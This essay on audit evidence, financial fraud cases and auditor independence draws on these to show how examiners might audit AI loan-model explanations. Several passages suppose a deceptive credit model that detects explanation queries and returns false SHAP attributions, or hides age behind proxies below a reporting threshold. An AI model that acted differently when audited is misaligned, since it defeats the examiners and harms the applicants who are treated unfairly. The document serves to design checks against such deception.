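An examiner would also have to decide how many mismatches between audited and live answers to tolerate, since updates and recording errors will cause some even at an honest bank. If the examiner allows 2% in the replay of 1,000 applications, a bank could treat 20 people differently and still pass. The history of the conformity factor is a reason to measure the rate of honest errors separately and to publish any extra allowance as a concession with an end date.

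## How financial auditors treat evidence the company controls

A road tester can fit an instrument to a car and measure its exhaust without the manufacturer's help, but auditors have no comparable way to check a company's accounts. The company keeps the ledgers, contracts and invoices, and it employs most of the people who can explain them. Auditors therefore follow standards for deciding how far to trust a piece of evidence, based on where it comes from and who handled it before it reached them.

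Two bodies write most of these standards. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt, sometimes with national additions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies and inspects the firms that audit them.

### Source and route

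*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), published by Ireland's audit supervisor, IAASA, is the Irish edition of the international standard on audit evidence. It ranks evidence in nearly the same way as its US counterpart, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*. Only the last row of this table is missing from the US list. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| More reliable | Less reliable | Example |
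| --- | --- | --- |
| A knowledgeable source outside the company | The company itself | A supplier's statement of what the company owes, rather than the company's own list |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence the auditor obtains secondhand or infers | Watching a manager check invoices, rather than asking whether managers check them |
| Company records under effective controls | Company records under weak controls | A ledger that only two people acting together can change, rather than one that any clerk can edit |
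| Original documents | Copies and scans | A signed contract, rather than a photocopy |
| Written evidence | Oral evidence | Minutes taken at a meeting, rather than somebody's later account of it |

The ranking has exceptions, because an outsider may not know the facts and an expert the company pays may not be objective. An auditor also cannot make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it, since ten internal reports that all draw on one false ledger are no more reliable than one.

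How evidence reaches the auditor matters as well as where it comes from. A bank statement comes from outside the company, but if the company downloads it and emails it to the auditor, the company has had a chance to edit it. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, a new PCAOB rule (2025) requires the auditor to find out where the company got such a file and how it stored and processed it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed the file, or test the controls over how the company handles such files.

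Reliable evidence can still be irrelevant. If an auditor suspects that a company is hiding debts, checking every debt in the ledger won't reveal the hidden ones, because they aren't recorded there. The auditor has to start elsewhere, for instance with payments made after the year's end or with suppliers' own statements. Similarly, an examiner can't discover an influence missing from an AI explanation by checking only the features that the explanation lists.

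The IAASB wants to tighten the international rules and is taking comments on its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) until 15 December 2026. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it. Depending on the circumstances, they would look at its accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and freedom from bias. The IAASB would also delete a phrase about accepting records and documents as genuine, although auditors still would not have to check the authenticity of every document. Information would become audit evidence only once the auditor had applied audit procedures to it. By that definition, an AI explanation that a supervisor files without checking it is not yet evidence.

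### Testing what the company produces

Auditors can't avoid using the company's own information. Both boards let them rely on it if they test its accuracy and completeness, and if it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

Suppose a company gives its auditor a list of 1,200 unpaid customer invoices worth €6 million. To test accuracy, the auditor picks invoices from the list and looks for the customer's order, the delivery note and any later payment. An invented sale may have none of these. To test completeness, the auditor picks delivery notes in the warehouse and checks that each one led to an invoice on the list or to a payment. The auditor also adds up the list again to check the total. Even an accurate list won't show which customers are late in paying unless it includes due dates.

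Auditors need to check a company's list in both directions. They find entries that should not be there by starting with the list and checking each entry against the underlying items, and they find omissions by starting with the items and checking that each is on the list. A bank could similarly give an examiner 1,000 accurate loan decisions and leave out the 50 that look discriminatory.

The PCAOB also lets auditors test the company's controls over the information instead of the information itself. A control might be a program that prevents staff from recording a sale without a delivery note. Such a control works well against careless staff but less well against executives, who may be able to override it.

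Auditors often don't test company data enough. PCAOB inspectors linked 17% of the deficiencies they found in their 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles to insufficient testing of the data's accuracy and completeness, or of the controls over it.

### Why management's word is not enough

Auditors ask managers many questions and sometimes get the answers in signed statements called written representations. These make it harder for managers to change their story, and under the international standard a refusal to sign one is itself evidence. But a signed answer still comes from the same source as a spoken one. The PCAOB states that questioning company staff does not by itself provide sufficient evidence, and IAASA's text is similar. The auditor needs something to corroborate the answer, preferably from outside the company.

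Managers can deceive in ways that other employees cannot. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a national edition of the new international standard on fraud, explains that managers are often able to manipulate records, present false information or override controls. It also warns that procedures that work against error may fail against fraud. If a clerk types €9,000 instead of €900, the ledger won't match the invoice, and the auditor will see the difference. But a manager who invents a sale can also invent a matching invoice.

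Auditors can't check some claims against independent evidence, such as a company's statement that it intends to keep a factory open. For a stated intention like this, the international standard suggests looking at whether managers have carried out their stated plans before, what reasons they give and whether they are able to do what they propose.

Both boards warn that staff may carry out a procedure differently when they are being observed, so an auditor who sees a careful stocktake learns only how the company counts stock when an auditor is present. Similarly, Volkswagen's engineers designed cars to control their emissions differently during tests.

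### One bank balance, from request to reply

An external confirmation is a written reply that a third party sends directly to the auditor. It should rank near the top of the table above because it comes from outside the company and the company doesn't handle it. The international rules are in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505* (2018) and the US rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023).

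Suppose a company reports €40 million in an account at a foreign bank. The auditor's request to confirm the balance goes through six steps, and a dishonest company could interfere with each of them.

| Step | How the company could interfere | What the auditor can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Choose the account and the questions | Leave an account or a loan off the list it supplies | Ask the bank about loans, guarantees and other dealings as well |
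| 2. Find the right person at the bank | Supply the address of an accomplice | Check the address against an independent source |
| 3. Obtain the company's authorisation, which the bank may require | Refuse, perhaps citing a dispute with the bank | Demand evidence for the reason, and treat an unreasonable refusal as a possible sign of fraud |
| 4. Send the request | Intercept it in the company's post room | Send it directly to the bank |
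| 5. Wait while the bank looks up the balance | Bribe or pressure a bank employee | Consider whether the person replying has a motive to mislead |
| 6. Receive the reply | Alter it or replace it with a forgery | Accept only a direct reply, and telephone the bank if anything looks wrong |

The wording of the auditor's request affects how reliable the reply is. If the auditor asks the bank to confirm a balance of €40 million, a busy employee may sign without checking. A blank form requires the employee to look up the amount and fill it in, but fewer recipients answer blank forms because they take more effort.

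Auditors sometimes send letters that ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. The lack of a reply then looks like agreement, even if the letter was lost or thrown away. The PCAOB does not accept such requests as sufficient on their own.

When a reply arrives, the auditor looks for signs of tampering. The PCAOB's examples are replies that come from a different address, lack a signature or other identification, or don't include a copy of the original request. If the bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask for another one. If no reliable reply comes, the auditor can view the account directly on the bank's secure website.

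Many replies now travel through an electronic service that connects auditors and banks. The Trusted Professional, citing a PCAOB publication, reported that some recipients will reply only through a particular service. Replies sent electronically bypass the post room but pass through another company. Under the US standard, the auditor must check that the service protects messages against interception and alteration, and must not use the service if the audited company can override that protection.

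Under US rules, an auditor must confirm cash held by third parties or look up the balance directly in the third party's own records, whereas under the international standards auditors only have to consider whether to use confirmations. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists February 2027 as the planned start of public consultation on revising ISA 505.

### McKesson & Robbins, Parmalat and Wirecard

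McKesson & Robbins was a large US drug company. Its president called himself F. Donald Coster, but he was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for fraud. At the end of 1937, the company reported about $87 million in assets, but roughly $19 million of that did not exist, including $10 million of goods and $9 million that customers supposedly owed.

The invented business existed only on paper. Five Canadian suppliers supposedly kept the goods in their own warehouses, a trading firm called W. W. Smith sold them, and a Montreal bank called Manning handled the money. All were fictitious or fronts for Coster, whose brothers helped him produce the documents. Price Waterhouse, the auditor, compared the documents with one another and found them consistent. It did not inspect the goods or write to the customers, and the profession did not require either at the time.

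The company's treasurer uncovered the fraud in 1938. He became suspicious of W. W. Smith and took the credit reports on the firm to the agency that had supposedly written them, which told him they were forgeries. In effect, he had asked for an external confirmation. The following year, the American accounting profession made it normal practice for auditors to attend stocktakes and to confirm debts directly with customers.

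Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003. Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, had claimed to hold nearly €4 billion at Bank of America. Bonlat's auditors, from the Italian firm of Grant Thornton, sought outside confirmation, which McKesson's auditors had neglected to do, and received a letter on the bank's letterhead. The bank later said that the letter was a forgery and that the account did not exist. According to press reports, the auditors had sent their request through Parmalat's own mail, and someone at the company had made the reply with a scanner and a fax machine.

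The company had produced the document itself, but it looked like a written statement from an independent bank, which is the best kind of evidence. ISA 505 now warns that every reply carries some risk of interception, alteration or fraud, which is why the auditor has to control both how the request is sent and how the reply comes back.

Deloitte audited the Parmalat group as a whole and relied on Grant Thornton's work on Bonlat. A 2006 EU directive made the group's auditor fully responsible for the opinion on the combined accounts, so an auditor who relies on another firm's check now has more reason to ask how that firm did it.

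Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts that a trustee managed in Asia. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that its auditor, EY, had for several years failed to check with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. The money had supposedly since moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY contacted those banks about the 2019 accounts, the banks replied that the documents were false. EY refused to approve the accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

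The trustee was formally independent of Wirecard, but it was not the bank, and it had been doing business with Wirecard. Under the US standard, auditors should now consider what they know about a third party's motives and objectivity. Germany's main response, a 2021 law, dealt mostly with supervision and with auditors' independence and liability, and left the method of confirming bank balances largely unchanged.

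Auditors have kept making these mistakes. In the Federal Register (2023), the PCAOB justified its new standard partly by citing continuing inspection findings and enforcement cases in which auditors had failed to keep control of confirmations. Its inspectors had also found auditors who never considered checking who had really sent an electronic reply. The defence against a Parmalat-style forgery was well known by then, so the remaining problem is getting auditors to use it every time.

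### Entries below the threshold

Parmalat and Wirecard forged answers to the auditor's questions. HealthSouth, a US chain of rehabilitation clinics, planned its fraud around where it knew the auditor would look, which is the closest accounting comes to an emissions defeat device.

HealthSouth overstated its profits by billions of dollars between the mid-1990s and 2002. Whenever real profits fell short of Wall Street's expectations, accounting staff made false entries to fill the gap. One method was to record ordinary expenses as equipment purchases. A company deducts an expense from its profit immediately but spreads the cost of equipment over several years, so each of these entries raised the current profit.

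A former bookkeeper testified that these entries were each between $500 and $4,999 because the auditors, Ernst & Young, examined only expenses above $5,000. Staying under that limit required many entries. Hiding $9.8 million, for example, would take 2,000 entries of $4,900 each.

The PCAOB permits auditors to examine every item above a certain amount, which can cover most of the money with little work. Under its evidence standard, however, the results cannot be projected onto the items below that threshold. Someone who knows the threshold can therefore hide false entries beneath it, much as Fiat used a timer based on the length of the official emissions test.

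If the auditor samples entries at random, the company can't hide false ones among those it expects the auditor to skip. Suppose a company has 40,000 small entries, of which 2,000, or 5%, are false. If the auditor draws 60 at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Even when the auditor draws a false entry, it is difficult to recognise if somebody has forged an invoice to go with it.

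An attribution report can also have a threshold. Suppose a bank reports only features that contribute at least 5 points to an applicant's score. If age contributes 15 points, the bank has to report it. But if the developer replaces age with five proxies for it, such as the length of the applicant's credit history, and each contributes 3 points, none of them appears in the report.

### Debts that disappear on the reporting date

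A bank's balance sheet shows what it owns and owes on one day, and everybody knows the date in advance. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008, took advantage of this.

Banks often borrow through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which they hand over securities for cash and promise to buy them back a few days later. Normally the securities stay on the balance sheet and the cash counts as a loan. In its version, Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash and argued that, under the accounting rules of the time, this extra margin made the deal a sale. The securities then left the balance sheet, and Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts. Shortly after the reporting date, it borrowed again and bought the securities back.

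This reduced the bank's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital. A bank with $400 billion of assets and $25 billion of capital has a leverage of 16. If it moves $50 billion of assets off the balance sheet and repays debt with the cash, its leverage falls to 350 / 25 = 14, even though it has promised to take the assets back within days. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had moved about $50 billion this way at the end of the second quarter of 2008. Lehman reported a net leverage of 12.1, which would have been 13.9 without the deals.

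Unlike HealthSouth's false entries, Lehman's transactions were real. The auditors, again Ernst & Young, knew of the accounting policy and maintained that the accounts followed the rules, so checking the documents more thoroughly would not have helped. The figures for the reporting date could be correct under those rules and still mislead anyone who took them as typical of the quarter, just as Volkswagen's laboratory results were correct for the laboratory but misled anyone who took them as typical of driving on the road.

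### Making the check harder to predict

Standard-setters responded to predictable audits by requiring some unpredictability. US auditors have had to include it in their procedures since a standard issued in 2002, a few months before HealthSouth's fraud became public. An auditor can test items normally considered too small to check, visit a site without notice, or change the date of a test or the way the sample is chosen. The IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) says that the revised ISA 240 strengthens this requirement and the testing of journal entries, the individual records that make up the ledger. The revised standard applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

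The argument for unpredictability is good, but there is little direct evidence that it works. The IAASB's fact sheet describes what the board hopes to achieve and gives no measurements. In an experiment that Kendall Bowlin published in 2011, participants played a game as auditors and managers. The auditors concentrated on accounts that looked risky, so the managers cheated in those that looked safe. Auditors prompted to think about the managers' strategy paid more attention to the safe-looking accounts. That supports the reasoning behind the rule, but a laboratory game can't show how many frauds the rule prevents.

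The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about cases they have investigated. In its 2022 report, the typical loss was about half as large at organisations that carried out surprise audits. This figure probably overstates the effect, because organisations that conduct surprise audits are likely to have other good controls. Most of the cases are also thefts by employees, not false accounts approved by the people in charge.

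Unpredictable audit tests make results harder to compare from year to year, and the auditor may lose time on items that turn out to be unimportant. If the auditor varies the tests in the same way every year, the company can also learn to anticipate them.

Reporting averages is a better remedy for tricks that depend on a date. Suppose a bank owes $400 billion on 85 days of a 90-day quarter and cuts this to $350 billion for the five days around the reporting date. The balance sheet shows $350 billion, but the daily average is (85 × 400 + 5 × 350) / 90, or about $397 billion. The bank would have to keep its debt down all quarter to bring the average down to $350 billion, which is what the regulator wanted.

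There is better evidence for requiring averages, because some banks report them and others report only the last day's figures. In a 2015 working paper for the US Office of Financial Research, Benjamin Munyan estimated that foreign banks withdrew about $170 billion from one US repo market at the end of each quarter and returned soon afterwards. The pattern was strongest for European banks, whose regulators looked at quarter-end figures. US banks, which had to report averages, showed no comparable drop. The two groups differ in other ways, but the timing is hard to explain without the difference in reporting rules.

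A known trick can persist for years. Lehman's version ended after US accounting standard-setters changed the rule behind it in 2011, but years later banks were still using ordinary, legal means to shrink their balance sheets for the reporting date. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in 2010 that companies disclose their average and highest short-term borrowing, but the proposal never became a general rule.

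An examiner of a credit model can apply the same idea by asking for a sample of decisions from every week of the year instead of a demonstration on the day of the audit. The sample has to come from records the bank can't rewrite.

### Grading four versions of an attribution report

Auditing standards do not cover AI explanations, and there is no agreed standard to use instead. The grades below therefore only illustrate how an auditor might reason.

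In the loan example, SHAP attributed 21 points to income, 15 to age and 4 to debt. Suppose the bank wants to hide the influence of age, so it reports 36 points for income, 4 for debt and none for age.

| Version of the report | Nearest kind of audit evidence | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer writes it | Work by the company's own specialist | Weak |
| The auditor reruns it on the developer's interface | A calculation the auditor repeats with company data | Weak to moderate |
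| The auditor reruns it on a copy the auditor holds | Direct inspection, if the copy is genuine | Moderate to strong |
| The auditor checks it against decision records that customers hold | External confirmation | Strong for the decisions, indirect for the weights |

When a company employs a specialist, such as an engineer who values an oil field, an auditor using the specialist's work under PCAOB rules considers how far the company can influence the specialist, tests the company data the specialist used, and evaluates the assumptions and methods. For an attribution report written by the developer, here the bank, the auditor would ask why the bank chose this comparison customer and would recalculate the weights from the eight scores behind them. These checks would expose an arithmetic error or a convenient assumption but not invented scores, since the bank can choose scores that produce the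 weights it wants.

When the auditor reruns the explanation on the developer's interface, the auditor sends the queries and calculates the weights, so the bank can't simply write down a false result. But the scores still come from the bank's computers, and if the model recognises explanation queries, the auditor would reproduce the false report. The US confirmation standard lets an auditor view a client's balance on the secure website of the bank that holds the account. An interface run by the audited party is more like a website that Parmalat might have built to display its balance at Bank of America. The rerun deserves a higher grade if the auditor sends the queries unannounced and mixes them with ordinary applications.

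If the auditor reruns the SHAP calculation on its own copy of the model, the bank can't see the queries or change the model while the auditor is working, and the auditor can send millions of queries without attracting attention. However, the bank may have handed over a different model from the one it uses, so the auditor has to establish that the copy is authentic. A genuine copy of a deceptive model also contains whatever the model uses to recognise SHAP queries, so standard queries may still produce false weights. The auditor therefore has to do more than repeat the bank's calculation, for example by comparing the model's answers to neighbouring queries and looking for sudden jumps.

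An auditor can check the copy against the letters that told customers whether the bank approved or refused their applications, since the bank can't alter those letters later. Suppose the auditor collects 150 letters, along with the information those customers gave the bank, runs each application through the copy, and finds that all 150 decisions match. If the copy disagreed with the bank's real decisions in 2% of cases, the chance of seeing no mismatch would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. So the true rate of disagreement is probably below 2%, provided that the customers are a random sample. At a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a year, the copy could still disagree with nearly 2,000 of them.

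The auditor should not get customers' names only from the bank, because the bank could, like Coster, supply people who say what it wants. Customers who volunteer may not be typical either.

The letters are good evidence that the copy makes the same decisions as the bank's model, but no customer can confirm that age contributed 15 points. A deceptive model would match every letter, just as it would pass a replay of recorded decisions. The letters can still contradict the report if they show that the bank refused younger customers far more often than otherwise similar older ones.

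## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most audits, the company being audited chooses the auditor and pays the fee. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the company can hire someone else next year, so an auditor who can obtain good evidence may still have a reason not to look for it or report it.

Audited parties very commonly hire their auditors directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. Auditors do have some reason to be strict, since an opinion from a firm that approves everything is worth little to investors. But a reputation for strictness takes time to bring in business, while losing a client reduces the auditor's income immediately.

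### Company auditors before and after 2002

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in outside partnerships. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. At the time, the profession largely supervised itself, and audit firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

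Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which applies to companies listed in the United States. It combined several remedies.

| Remedy | What the Act requires | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consulting ban | Auditors may not sell audit clients services such as bookkeeping, valuation or the design of financial software | Tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves it |
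| Rotation | The partner in charge of an audit must hand over after five years | The same firm can stay indefinitely |
| Audit committee | Directors with no other paid ties to the company appoint and oversee the auditor and set the fee | The company still pays |
| Public inspection | The PCAOB registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them | Inspectors see only a sample of audits |

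Evidence for the consulting ban is mixed. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson reported that companies buying more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat profit expectations, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. In 2004, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz studied companies that had to correct published accounts, a more direct sign of a failed audit. They found no significant link between corrections and the fees auditors received for financial systems or internal audit work, two of the services the Act banned. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors corrected their accounts less often.

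Duflo and colleagues recall that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, but Congress did not require companies to change audit firms. Italy already did, with discouraging results. The rule forced Parmalat to replace Grant Thornton as its main auditor in 1999, but Grant Thornton continued to audit subsidiaries, including the one with the forged bank letter. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that Italian companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years, probably because a new auditor has to learn the business. In 2016 the EU nevertheless began requiring companies to change audit firms, usually after ten years.

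Audit committees seem to give auditors some protection from dismissal. Carcello and Neal (2003) studied companies whose auditors had warned that the business might not survive. Companies whose committees were more independent were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards. But when Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010) interviewed 30 experienced auditors, many said that managers still strongly influenced who got the job.

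The evidence for public inspection is better. Some countries have refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these firms with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Countries that block inspections may differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

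### How KPMG obtained the inspection list

Auditors are themselves inspected, and they can try to predict the inspection. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had done badly in its inspections. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected for 2013, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC: KPMG Employees Used Stolen Data, Cheated on Exams*. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB associate director who had helped to inspect the firm. Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied its inspection plans to his own computer.

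KPMG staff later obtained the confidential list of audits that the board planned to inspect in 2016. According to the SEC's order, they reviewed and revised the working papers for some of these audits after KPMG had issued its opinions. The firm's inspection results improved substantially. The revisions could not help investors who had relied on the original audits, and the better results were weak evidence about the quality of audits that were not on the list.

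The SEC charged six accountants, some of them former PCAOB staff (*Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, 2018). KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) reports that many of the firm's auditors had also cheated on internal training exams by sharing answers.

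Public inspection therefore needs its own protection against leaks and against inspectors who hope to work for the firms they inspect. KPMG wanted the list because the inspection results mattered to it, so the case doesn't show that inspection is useless.

### Choosing the laboratory

European carmakers had even more choice over who tested and approved their cars than companies have over their auditors. A manufacturer could apply for approval in any EU country, and the approval was valid in all of them. The national authority relied on a testing company, known as a technical service, which the manufacturer normally selected and paid. The tests often took place in the manufacturer's own laboratory. National authorities also had reason to be accommodating because approvals brought in fees and work for local testing companies.

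In 2016, the European Commission proposed to end the direct financial link between carmakers and testing companies. The 2018 law relied mainly on supervision instead. Besides the checks on cars already in use, it introduced regular audits of testing companies and reviews of national authorities by other countries' authorities. The Commission can now fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per car. Manufacturers still choose which national authority to apply to and normally hire the testing company.

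It is hard to tell how much these changes achieved, because they took effect in September 2020, three years after road tests became compulsory for new models, and new diesels were already much cleaner by then.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence about who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. In the original scheme, each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons of the year to measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney gas. The firm sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

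The scheme already had some familiar safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to requalify every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, auditors often did not take all the measurements they reported.

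In 2009, the researchers worked with the regulator to randomly divide 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two nearly equal groups. One group continued to hire its own auditors. The experiment changed four things for the other group.

1. **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
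3. **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, typically about ten days later. The auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. **Accuracy bonus.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

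Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants that still hired their own auditors, so the researchers could measure false reporting in both groups. The contrast was clearest for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the repeat checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

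| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, at random | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, plant-hired auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat checks did. The reform cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the 39% in the table suggests.

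The reform changed how the same auditors reported, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firms across the two years and found that the firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when the plant had not chosen them.

### Effects on pollution

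About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants and found that it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% reduction.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reports. Its standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is barely statistically significant by the usual test. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine, such as the plants' earlier violations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

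The dirtiest plants polluted less, but many still exceeded the legal limits, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below 1.5 times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from honest reports. If the regulator had never punished anyone, honest reports might have had no effect on pollution.

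Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version of the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Auditors are allocated at random and paid a predetermined fee, and academic experts recheck their work. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so regulators can't influence the choice either. The plants pay the fixed cost of the audit. The audited party can therefore still fund the audit, as long as it can't use the money to pick or reward the auditor.

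### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if the fee is fixed, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take both the higher fee and a bribe.

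Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. The pollution levels that auditors reported in the reformed group had been falling in the first year, but they jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other group, when the bonus began. However, the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

The repeat checks may also have had an effect of their own, since plant-hired auditors reported more accurately at one plant when the colleges had recently checked their work at another. Even occasional checks can deter cheating. If each false reading has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who invents ten has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none will be checked.

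Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they were auditing, yet they reported differently at the two kinds of plant.

Auditors in both groups of the experiment still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly on the day. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for plants or auditors to find ways of corrupting the people who do the repeat checks.

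### Inspection stations that compete for customers

Car owners in New York State choose which private garage does their compulsory emissions inspection. The state fixes the price, so a garage cannot win customers by charging less, but it can win them by passing cars that should fail. It has a reason to do so, because a customer may spend thousands of dollars a year there on repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year.

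They analysed 28 million inspections at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which differences between cars and places they took into account. Only 7% of cars failed, so even the lowest estimate means that each additional competitor led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

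The researchers did not observe the cheating directly, and garages in crowded areas might differ for innocent reasons. Two comparisons make an innocent explanation less likely. Garages that inspected only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city or a power company, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. The effect also depended on how easy the test was to manipulate.

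The inspection reads a car's diagnostic computer. A mechanic can erase stored fault codes, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after more driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete self-checks, but newer cars were allowed only one. Each competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on that of the newer ones, so the stricter limit made it harder for garages to favour their customers.

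A harder test did not stop every form of cheating. Bennett and colleagues mention that 1,400 deficient cars in Atlanta passed within five months because somebody had read the data from a different, clean car. A bank would be cheating in much the same way if it gave an examiner a different model from the one it uses.

New York also supervised its garages, and in 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Fixed prices and state checks therefore did not remove the pressure on garages to be lenient while customers could still choose their garage. This fits the argument that Gujarat's reform needed random assignment as well as a fixed fee, though the New York study is not an experiment and concerns a very different market.

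### Who appoints AI auditors

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's supplier. But the employer or supplier hires and pays the auditor, and the city does not license auditors or routinely repeat their work.

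The city's rule also shows that an audit requirement can fail whether or not auditors are independent. Wright and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. Many of the others may not have been covered, since employers have considerable discretion over whether the law applies to their tools.

Illinois chose a broader audit for companies that develop the most capable AI models, under a law known as SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor does not have to test whether the model's explanations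 are truthful.

The law gives the auditor wide access, including to unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the next year's auditor, and an auditor can expect a harsh report to affect that choice.

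Only the Illinois attorney general enforces the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The office can act against a developer that breaks the rules. That power differs from the PCAOB's regular inspections of auditors.

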